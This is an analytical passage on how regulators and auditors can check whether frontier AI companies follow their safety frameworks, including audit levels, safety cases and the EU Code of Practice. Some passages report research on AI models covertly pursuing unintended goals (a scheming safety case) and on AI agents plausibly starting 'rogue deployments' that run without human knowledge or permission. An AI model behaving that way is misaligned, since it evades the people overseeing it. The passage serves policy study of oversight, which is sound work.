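The company must also decide how much to disclose and to whom. It could disclose nothing, announce that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its plans for fixing any problems. It could also give different people different versions. A regulator mainly needs the full findings, whatever the public sees. Homewood and colleagues see value in this but warn that it might make companies more guarded with reviewers.

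Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep control of the text and to state whether any redactions affect their conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to this. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings. The public would then learn only the purpose and dates of the assessment. Such a clause may persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it again lets the company choose what to omit.

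Timing affects what a reviewer can find. If companies choose when reviews happen, they may wait until their records look good. Annual reviews prevent this, but staff may behave better just before the reviewer arrives, and a review each January would come four months after a September release. A review triggered by a planned release happens when it matters most, and any good behaviour it prompts is well timed, although companies are likely to resist the delay. Charnock and colleagues also consider unannounced visits, which give a better picture of normal practice but are hard to arrange when a reviewer needs vetting and a company laptop. They would prefer to have evaluators at the company continuously.

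### Three sizes of review

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three versions, which companies can mix.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
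| Method | Grade the framework's own sentences | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | A public statement that the review happened | The overall result in public and a summary for selected outsiders | A public summary and detailed results for selected outsiders |
| If the company fails | No delay | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
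| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version may add very little to a documentation review. The reviewer sees public documents, organisation charts and signed statements by managers, as well as board minutes, executive interviews and any earlier internal reviews. A regulator already has the public documents and could ask for most of the rest. In the security example, the reviewer might read that the tests take place every three months, but couldn't open the test logs. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that structural information alone may not reveal gaps in compliance.

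A company that announces a review by a famous accounting firm without publishing the findings could create false assurance, because the public may assume that the firm found nothing wrong. Charnock and colleagues warn of a similar problem with announcements of embedded assessments.

A separate check starts becoming worthwhile with the more ambitious version. A reviewer with access to tickets, internal reports and the staff who run the tests could check most of the four security controls, but would have to trust the company's reports for some test dates. In the comprehensive version, the reviewer could open the logs and repeat a test. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version as a first review.

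Brundage and colleagues' levels of assurance support the same conclusion. At the first level, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value and can't detect gaps between its documents and its practice. At the second level, which takes months or longer, they can find such gaps in the areas they examine, and could confirm that a company followed its release procedure for a particular model. A law that required only the first level would therefore be easier to meet but would do little to check adherence.

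### Leaks

A reviewer who can see how a company protects its models could reveal its weak points, deliberately or through carelessness. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. The figure isn't specific to reviewers, so it shows that outsiders can be a risk but not how large the risk from a review would be.

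The remedies are well established. Companies can vet reviewers, limit each one to the files they need, record what they open and make them read the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. The European Central Bank's inspectors, for example, work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. Reviewers can also protect their own systems, and METR (2026) reports that it tests and audits its security at least once a year.

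These remedies are convincing, partly because checking adherence rarely requires a company's most valuable secrets. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, and a reviewer could check almost any test date or approval without seeing any of these. But a list of failed security measures would help an attacker, so the reviewer should probably read it on site and take no copy. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join one immediately.

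The main danger is that a company could use its protections against leaks, such as the power to inspect a reviewer's notes or refuse access to a file, to hide an embarrassing finding. CNA relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

### Wrong results

A review can wrongly clear a company or wrongly accuse it. To reduce both risks, Homewood and colleagues recommend giving reviewers enough information, choosing people with the right expertise, and avoiding firms that sell the company other services, such as consulting or model evaluations.

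The advice on information and expertise is sound, but the advice on conflicts of interest is hard to follow. Homewood and colleagues' own more ambitious version pairs an accounting firm with an evaluation organisation, and the organisations that understand frontier models best often already test them for developers. An evaluator that takes no fee for its testing would avoid this conflict, but requiring one would leave even fewer organisations to choose from.

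Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows how easily an evaluator can have commercial ties to a developer. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund its work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture may still do the work well, but regulators would have good reason to discount a favourable report until they knew how much other business depended on the relationship.

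### Vague commitments

Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace vague wording with if-then commitments, which state what will trigger an action. Instead of promising to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", OpenAI could promise to bring in outside testers whenever a model scores within a certain distance of a threshold. Homewood and colleagues also want reviewers to list the commitments that need clearer wording. This would work technically, but only the company can rewrite its framework, and a reviewer it hired can't force it to. Until the wording changes, the control list is more useful because it makes the company commit to an interpretation of the vague wording.

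### Staff who stay silent

Homewood and colleagues count on employees telling reviewers things they haven't told their managers, but warn that employees may also withhold some of what they know. Staff may fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. They may also stand to lose money if a bad finding delays a release, and one study Homewood and colleagues cite found that groups can act dishonestly when they share a reward. Lawyers may worry that a record of a known problem will later help prove negligence.

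Confidentiality rules make this worse. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with a safety organisation. The researchers warned that their dismissal could discourage staff from speaking openly. OpenAI replied that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it had found a serious breach of trust, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whichever side is right, employees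 who meet outside reviewers after this will want to know exactly what they may share.

Telling staff that they may talk to the reviewer is the easiest of Homewood and colleagues' remedies and probably the best. A company can state in writing that its confidentiality agreements don't prevent staff from answering the reviewer's questions. Anthropic has done something similar by encouraging employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

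Anonymous surveys and private interviews are less reliable. If only three people know that a team skipped a test, their manager can easily guess who reported it. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps after retaliation has happened, but many people would rather avoid a legal fight. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance, but these could discourage reporting, because employees would lose money if the company failed a review.

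Reviewers who have access to records can also rely less on people's willingness to talk. A reviewer with the test logs for 20 security measures may notice a skipped test even if nobody mentions it. But logs rarely show why someone skipped the test or whether a manager told them to, so the reviewer would still need someone to talk.

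## The view that the framework's adequacy matters more than adherence to it

A company could follow its framework fully, satisfy a reviewer who had read every log, and still release a dangerous model because the framework didn't require the test that would have exposed the danger. Proponents of this view therefore think the debate over document review and independent checks focuses on the wrong question. They argue that a regulator should spend its limited time on whether the framework is good enough, on the model itself, or on how the whole company handles risk.

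Most researchers who stress adequacy would probably keep some check on adherence as well. The pure version is still worth spelling out, because it would tell a regulator to leave adherence alone. It needs four premises:

1. Current frameworks would not keep risk acceptable even if companies followed them exactly.
2. Better adherence would therefore remove little of the danger.
3. Regulators can't afford to check both adequacy and adherence.
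4. Regulators can judge adequacy well enough to act on the answer.

### How weak the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks low scores, but they also calculated that a company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore write much better frameworks without waiting for new science.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that many frameworks don't explicitly link a model's capabilities to the harm they could cause. Without that link, a reader can't tell how much risk a company accepts when it sets a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that outsiders often can't compare or audit companies' thresholds, so a company can justify its release speed while claiming to meet commitments similar to its competitors'. So two companies could both pass an adherence assessment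 while exposing the public to very different risks.

This is good evidence that the frameworks don't show that risk would stay acceptable, but weaker evidence that risk would be unacceptable, since a company may do more than it writes down.

### Why the two checks multiply

The main reply to the adequacy view is that a good framework nobody follows doesn't protect anyone either. In a simple model, the company removes *a* × *f* of a risk, where *a* is the share the framework would remove if the company followed it exactly, and *f* is the share of that protection the company delivers.

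| | *a* | *f* | Risk removed | With perfect adherence | With a perfect framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak framework, mostly followed | 30% | 90% | 27% | 30% | 90% |
| Strong framework, often ignored | 80% | 40% | 32% | 80% | 40% |

Perfection isn't realistic, but smaller improvements follow the same pattern. With the weak framework, ten more percentage points on *a* would remove another 9% of the risk, while ten more on *f* would remove another 3%. An improvement of a given size removes more risk when it raises the lower figure.

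So better adherence removes little of the danger only if frameworks are weak and companies already mostly follow them. Nobody has good figures for *f*. The 2025 safety report cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, which is also much harder for outsiders to observe. One study of earlier commitments can't establish how well companies follow their current frameworks, but it is a reason not to assume near-perfect adherence. A regulator who wanted to rely on that assumption would have to check adherence at least once.

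The model is rough because some promises matter more than others. Leaving one monitoring system switched off could remove most of a company's protection, while skipping a dozen minor forms could remove almost none.

Checking adequacy and checking adherence can compete for money and staff even if their effects multiply. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the American government centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But ordinary auditors can do much of the adherence work, so a regulator could probably afford a narrow check on the few promises that its judgement of adequacy depends on.

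Whether regulators can judge adequacy well is less certain. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) argued that regulators might want to start practising early, because the skills and tools would take time to develop. Safety cases and government testing are the two main ways to go beyond the framework's text.

### A safety case judged by a regulator

A safety case argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal start of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a version in which the regulator sets a maximum level of risk. The developer identifies the hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, evaluates its safeguards and argues that the remaining risk is below the limit. The regulator then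 looks for flaws in the argument. A company can satisfy a framework by carrying out the listed steps, whether or not they work, but in a safety case it has to show that they work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks commonly call for a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. An adherence assessment could confirm that the company wrote one, but it would not normally establish whether the argument was convincing.

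Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, covering the risk that the model might covertly pursue goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument for about one day a week over three months.

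The reviewers found a problem with DeepMind's underlying assumption that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and that an AI would therefore need exceptional stealth to do so. No stealth was needed when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, or when a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The reviewers also thought the tests gave only weak support for the claim that Gemini would lack the two abilities in real use. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. All of these problems would have remained even if DeepMind had run every test exactly as promised.

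METR found a similar gap in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. But it based that view partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". An adherence assessment might have recorded only that Anthropic had produced the report it promised.

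People who assess adherence can also answer questions that people who review only the argument can't. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case when deciding to release Gemini or had written it purely as research. Someone with access to the release records could probably find out quickly.

A good safety case may even need evidence about adherence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that product testing alone is never sufficient in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and that a developer should also provide assurance about its processes and organisation. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and they criticise existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. A safety case showing that a developer made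 careful decisions throughout development would have to draw on much the same records as an adherence assessment. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes making safety cases part of frameworks, with each informing changes to the other.

Safety cases can also become box-ticking. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made. A regulator also can't expect a safety case to produce a reliable probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found it difficult to quantify confidence in an argument about cyber misuse, although trying to do so could improve the argument. A regulator that set a limit such as "less than a 1% chance of catastrophe" would therefore still have to judge whether it had been met.

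### Testing by government institutes

Government testers can look for dangers that a framework doesn't mention and that an adherence assessment would find only by luck. For example, an institute with access to Astra could test it for manipulation, even though OpenAI's framework doesn't require that. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American institutes have already found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them.

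A test that finds a dangerous ability in a model is more informative than one that doesn't. If testers get a model to break into a well-protected network, the model clearly has that ability, but if they fail, they may have used the wrong methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems became more complex.

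Testers also need access, and governments can't currently count on it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic didn't let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September 2026, though the institute did test Astra. The American scheme is voluntary and gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither side has to publish the results or disclose that a test took place. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described the scheme as testing hacking abilities, so it may do little about other dangers.

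A government tester doesn't need the developer as a client, but it may face political pressure. The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors under government oversight, partly because this spreads power over AI among more institutions.

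Even an excellent test in the month before release would show little about how the company guarded the model's weights during development, and nothing about whether it will keep its monitoring running afterwards. An adherence assessment can answer these questions about conduct if the framework contains promises about them.

### Assessing the whole company

Some risks arise from models that a company uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. This finding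 didn't depend on whether any company had broken its commitments.

Broadening an assessment doesn't make it more independent, and the pilot still relied on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected which redactions it challenged.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose the fullest version of a company-wide assessment. They define such an audit as one in which an outside party, with deep and secure access to non-public information, rigorously verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying the claims includes checking whether the developer adheres to its framework. The evaluation can cover the framework's adequacy, provided that the standards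 come from outside the company.

They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. For each, the auditor would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who makes safety decisions and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

They intend this breadth to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm inside a system that lets it use many tools over a long period. A company may protect its public service but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without the public safeguards.

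Auditors would need equally broad access. They might need versions of a model without its safeguards, to find out what it could do if the safeguards failed. At higher levels of assurance, they might also need the model's weights. They would read incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, interview staff, and examine records of computing use, which could reveal a large undisclosed training run.

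### The four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept without checking. They made their estimates in January 2026 and describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
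| 2, moderate | Months or more | Partial access to models' inner workings, sample logs, decision records, staff across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

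At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding is mainly about the system and provides little information about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at this level.

A level 2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described, reads release checklists, and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers use. This can expose sloppy practice or a company that reported only its favourable results. The auditor still assumes that unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic looks like a step towards this level, though METR uses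 it to assess risk, not specifically to check whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

At level 3, several audit teams follow the company for years and may examine any system or decision. They review major training runs and releases as they happen, and someone other than the company pays them. They should catch most concealment, but a company that tampered with the monitoring equipment might still fool them.

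At Level 4, auditors assume that the company is determined to cheat and has the resources to do it well. They check the hardware for tampering, visit sites at short notice and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety. Even then, auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion.

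### Joining adherence and adequacy in one audit

A joint audit can show why a safeguard failed, which neither check can do alone. For the company that promised to test its security measures regularly, the auditor could check the test logs for a sample of measures and then hire specialists to attack those measures. If the specialists got in even though the company had done everything it promised, the framework would need to change, but a better framework wouldn't help if they got in because someone had switched a measure off. A regulator who saw only the successful attack might demand the wrong remedy.

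It is hard to find a standard for judging whether a framework is adequate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and generally just require companies to have some kind of policy. An auditor with only the company's own framework to measure against would be assessing adherence, even if the audit were described as assessing adequacy. The EU's Code calls for developers to assess both adequacy and adherence themselves, but a developer's idea of adequacy may itself need checking. Brundage and colleagues mention a proposal for governments to set the level of risk that companies must stay below, and for private bodies to find efficient ways of achieving it.

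Until governments do something like this, auditors who find that a company followed its framework could at least report separately that they had no agreed standard for judging whether the framework was good enough. A regulator needs both findings stated equally clearly.

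## How the European Union's Code of Practice handles the choice

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice promise to check at least once a year whether their safety framework is good enough and whether they followed it. Their own staff can do this, and the Code doesn't oblige the companies to send the result to the AI Office. The experts who drafted the Code proposed a separate adherence assessment in December 2024, removed it in March 2025 and restored a version of it in July.

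The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but leaves most of the method open. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code or by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Having an alternative gave companies some influence over the Code's text. According to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, several large developers had said they would not sign the second draft.

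### The second draft's adherence assessment

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained the fullest version of the idea. Six months after placing a model on the market, a company had to carry out an adherence assessment. It had to answer four questions and support the answers with sufficient evidence:

- Did the model adhere to the relevant framework?
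- Did the Model Reports adhere to the framework, and did they provide enough evidence to assess compliance with it?
- Had the company put its safeguards and assessments after release in place as the Model Report described?
- Did the Model Reports document any new risks that the framework had not identified?

The question about safeguards after release would have added the most to documentation review. In a Model Report filed on release day, a company can describe the monitoring it plans to run, but it can't show that the monitoring was still running five months later.

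The company could have its own staff do the assessment or hire outsiders. Either way, the findings went to the part of the board that supervises management. The chairs also suggested performance indicators, which they called preliminary. One was a positive result from an external auditor. Another was that the assessments "yield a positive result". This would have been a mistake, because staff who know that success means a positive result have a reason not to look hard for lapses.

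A company that released three models in a year would have had to write at least five assessments, three of its adherence to its framework and at least two of the framework's adequacy.

### Why the chairs removed it

The second draft drew 336 submissions. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs reported that many people, especially providers, expected the assessments to create "too much paperwork without commensurate gain". They objected most strongly to the adherence assessment and to the frequency of assessments, which they wanted to follow material changes instead of a fixed timetable. The chairs accepted this and removed the adherence assessment.

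This was the duplication argument, and worrying about paperwork is reasonable. But the chairs' summary contains no estimate of how many hours the assessments would take or how many lapses they would find, so it is weak evidence that the adherence assessment would have achieved little, though it is good evidence that companies disliked it.

The preference for acting only after material changes also suits checks of adequacy better than checks of adherence. A developer will probably notice if its model gains a dangerous new ability, and can then ask whether the framework still covers the risk. But a team can stop running a routine test without any visible effect, so the company may discover the lapse only through a scheduled check.

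The third draft still addressed adherence in two places. In a yearly adequacy assessment, companies had to ask whether there was "strong reason to believe" they would adhere to the framework over the next 12 months. The best evidence for such a forecast is what the company did over the previous 12 months, but the draft no longer required companies to examine that on a fixed schedule.

The other surviving check was more substantial. Whenever a material change undermined the case for a model's safety, the company had to update its Model Report and assess there whether it had adhered to the framework for that model. It then had to give the AI Office the unredacted update within five business days. Officials would therefore have received a written account of adherence, even though the chairs had formally removed the adherence assessment.

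However, this check covered only the period since the previous Model Report. Companies file their first report by the time they release a model, so the check would never have covered the tests they had promised to run before release. If nothing material changed after release, they would not have had to do the check at all.

### The dispute over outside assessors

Providers also objected to outside assessors, but for risk assessments of models, not checks of adherence. In the second draft, the chairs summarised reactions to their first proposal. Providers thought the field was too young for strict mandates and that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared it could lead to new models effectively needing prior approval. Other participants wanted compulsory outside testing before release.

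The chairs responded by limiting the requirement to cases where a company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market, or where it lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk itself. In the third draft, they broadened it again to every systemic risk a company identified, with exemptions for models similar to existing safe ones. They gave companies until November 2025 to find assessors.

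Industry groups kept objecting. CCIA complained about "burdensome external risk assessments", and DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, said the AI Act did not require them (Euronews, 2025). Twelve associations called the draft's reporting obligations too cumbersome in an open letter (Agence Europe, *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*).

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the objections in more detail. It is unsigned, but entries in Germany's Lobbyregister (2025), where companies disclose their lobbying, suggest that it came from Microsoft. The paper argues that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, and that few outsiders are qualified to assess systemic risks. It also argues that the chairs should drop a proposed adequacy assessment for each new model. Companies would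 have had to submit the assessment four weeks after notifying the AI Office of the model, usually before they had finished training it.

Microsoft did not single out the adherence check in updated Model Reports, but one of its arguments applies to that check too. Companies would already have promised to implement their frameworks throughout development, and Microsoft thought this "should suffice as a commitment" that they would put appropriate safeguards in place. The promise does suffice as a commitment, but the regulator still has difficulty finding out whether the company kept it.

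The final Code has no separate adequacy assessment for each model, but it requires companies to have independent evaluators test their models. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as an existing one, or if it searched early and still couldn't appoint qualified evaluators. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

The Code requires companies to have outsiders test their models but not check whether the companies follow their safety frameworks. This is odd because the shortage of qualified evaluators, one of the companies' better arguments against outside checks, is less of a problem for adherence checks than for model testing.

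### The final Code's yearly assessment

Measure 1.3 of the AI Office's final Code requires a single "Framework assessment" that covers both the adequacy of a company's framework and the company's adherence to it. The company must do one every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that adequacy or adherence has materially declined or will do so. A serious incident could provide such grounds.

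For adherence, the company must cover any times it has not followed the framework since the last assessment and why, as well as any measures it needs to take to keep following it. If the findings point to a risk of future lapses, it must make a plan to correct the problem.

If OpenAI's new safeguards for Astra were part of its framework, a Framework assessment would have to cover each instance in which internal workloads did not comply with them and explain why it happened. The assessment could then provide details missing from OpenAI's brief account of those workloads.

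| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company checks its past adherence | Six months after each model's release | When a material change requires a new Model Report | Every 12 months, or sooner if it has grounds for concern |
| What it checks | The model, its Model Reports and safeguards after release | Adherence for one model since its last Model Report | Any non-adherence since the last assessment, with reasons |
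| Who may do it | Staff or outsiders | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who must receive the finding | The board | The AI Office | Not specified |

The final version seems a sensible compromise on timing. A company with three releases a year might write one assessment instead of five, but the fixed date will eventually require it to look for lapses that haven't drawn attention. But the chairs gave up some useful detail. Companies no longer have to compare their conduct after release with the Model Report, and the Code doesn't specify what evidence an assessment needs.

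AI developers can do the whole assessment in-house, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for independent audits. The Code calls for someone to give the board assurance about how the company manages risk, with outside help "as appropriate". The third draft described an internal audit function that was organisationally independent of the executives, as part of one accepted way to meet this requirement. The final Code mentions only an internal audit function "or equivalent". An executive who wanted to release a model quickly could therefore have authority over the people who check whether the company kept its promises.

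### Who sees the result

The Code contains deadlines for sending the AI Office frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, but no requirement to send the Framework assessment.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Framework | Unredacted, within five business days of the company confirming it |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and supplies an interim report |
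| First report on a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days of the company learning of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |
| Framework assessment | Probably on request |
| Records of how the company manages risk | On request |

Measure 10.1 probably requires companies to be able to produce evidence of the Framework assessment. Companies must keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they follow the Code's safety chapter. The glossary treats a company's work on its framework as a form of mitigation, so on a natural reading these records must cover the Framework assessment.

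But companies need not compile this evidence until the AI Office asks for it. The Code requires them to keep four kinds of documentation for at least ten years, such as detailed descriptions of their model evaluations, but the Framework assessment is not among them. The third draft would have required companies to keep every completed adequacy assessment until at least a year after the model's retirement.

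Officials may also learn of a lapse indirectly, because a company that changes its framework must send the AI Office the new version with a changelog explaining how and why it changed. For example, a company that skipped a promised monthly test and then deleted the promise would have to explain the deletion. If it resumed the tests instead, it would record the lapse in its Framework assessment, and officials might never learn of it.

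A reasonable argument for keeping the assessment internal is that staff may write more frankly for their own board than for a regulator, and a frank account is more likely to get problems fixed. However, the Code doesn't guarantee that the board sees it either. It mentions board approval of the Framework assessment only as an example of what smaller companies might do. The AI Office can also probably request the document, so a company's lawyers may edit it as if officials were going to read it.

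Requiring companies to send the assessment would give the AI Office little extra to read. The chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, so the office would receive roughly that many assessments in a quiet year. The chairs also recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. On that timetable, the Commission could add the requirement in mid-2027.

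### What the Model Report can show about adherence

The AI Office can partly check adherence using the documents it already receives. In the Model Report, a company must describe how it decided to proceed, which versions of the model it is releasing or using, and what access and resources its testers had. It must also describe every safeguard it has implemented and the limitations of each.

An official can compare the Model Report with the developer's framework. Suppose the developer promised in its framework to check customers' identities once a model reaches a certain risk tier. If the report places the model in that tier but doesn't mention identity checks, the official has found a likely breach without a separate assessment.

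Tests during development are harder to check this way. Companies must name in their frameworks the trigger points at which they will run lighter evaluations, such as amounts of computing power used in training. Suppose a company promises a test each time the computing power doubles, and skips one of five. The Model Report must include all results relevant to understanding the model's risks, but a skipped test produces no result to include. The company might also leave out the results of the four tests it ran, because it considers tests of an unfinished model irrelevant to the finished one. In a Framework assessment, the company would have to record the skipped test if its staff had noticed it.

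Updates to the Model Report help cover a company's conduct after release. A company must normally send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with an updated description of its safeguards. It can skip this update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month.

A company that did not change its model but dismissed half the staff who monitor misuse might therefore not have to send a six-monthly update. It would still have to send one if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the dismissals materially undermined its case for the model's safety. But the company makes that judgement first, and the AI Office may not know there is anything to question.

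### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can require a company to provide documentation and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. This power should cover both a Framework assessment and the test records behind it. If the information isn't sufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

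For checking adherence, the power to request information is more useful than the power to evaluate models, because records can show what the company did. But officials have to know which records to request, and the company's staff select and assemble them. In the third draft, signatories also promised to clarify information in interviews if the AI Office asked. The final Code doesn't include that promise, which is a loss, because people can often explain why a record is missing.

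The penalties are large enough to make companies careful. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

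This makes the case for relying on documents considerably stronger in Europe than in California, provided that the AI Office has some chance of discovering a wrong answer. Since a company can be fined for a negligent wrong answer, it also has a good reason to check its records before it answers.

European law is weaker in another respect. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates California's SB 53. In Europe, it breaks a commitment in a voluntary code, and the Commission would probably have to show that it had also failed to meet its duties under the AI Act. A minor lapse might not amount to such a failure.

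The law sets out what the Commission can do with these powers, but by early December 2026 the Commission had held them for only four months, so how it will use them is less clear. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, argued that the credibility of Europe's rules depended on "robust oversight" by the AI Office and real consequences for companies that don't comply. The AI Office could most simply start by requesting every signatory's latest Framework assessment. Its technical staff, whose numbers the chairs wanted to increase greatly, could then choose a few reported lapses and ask for the original records. They should also ask for records from a company that reported no lapses, since it may not have looked for them.

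### Who signed

Only companies that signed the safety chapter have committed to do a Framework assessment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, and MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* reported that Microsoft had signed as well. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that has not signed the Code must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act, and the Commission can still demand information from it, but the company has not promised under the Code to check whether it follows its own framework.

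## How American states and the White House handle the choice

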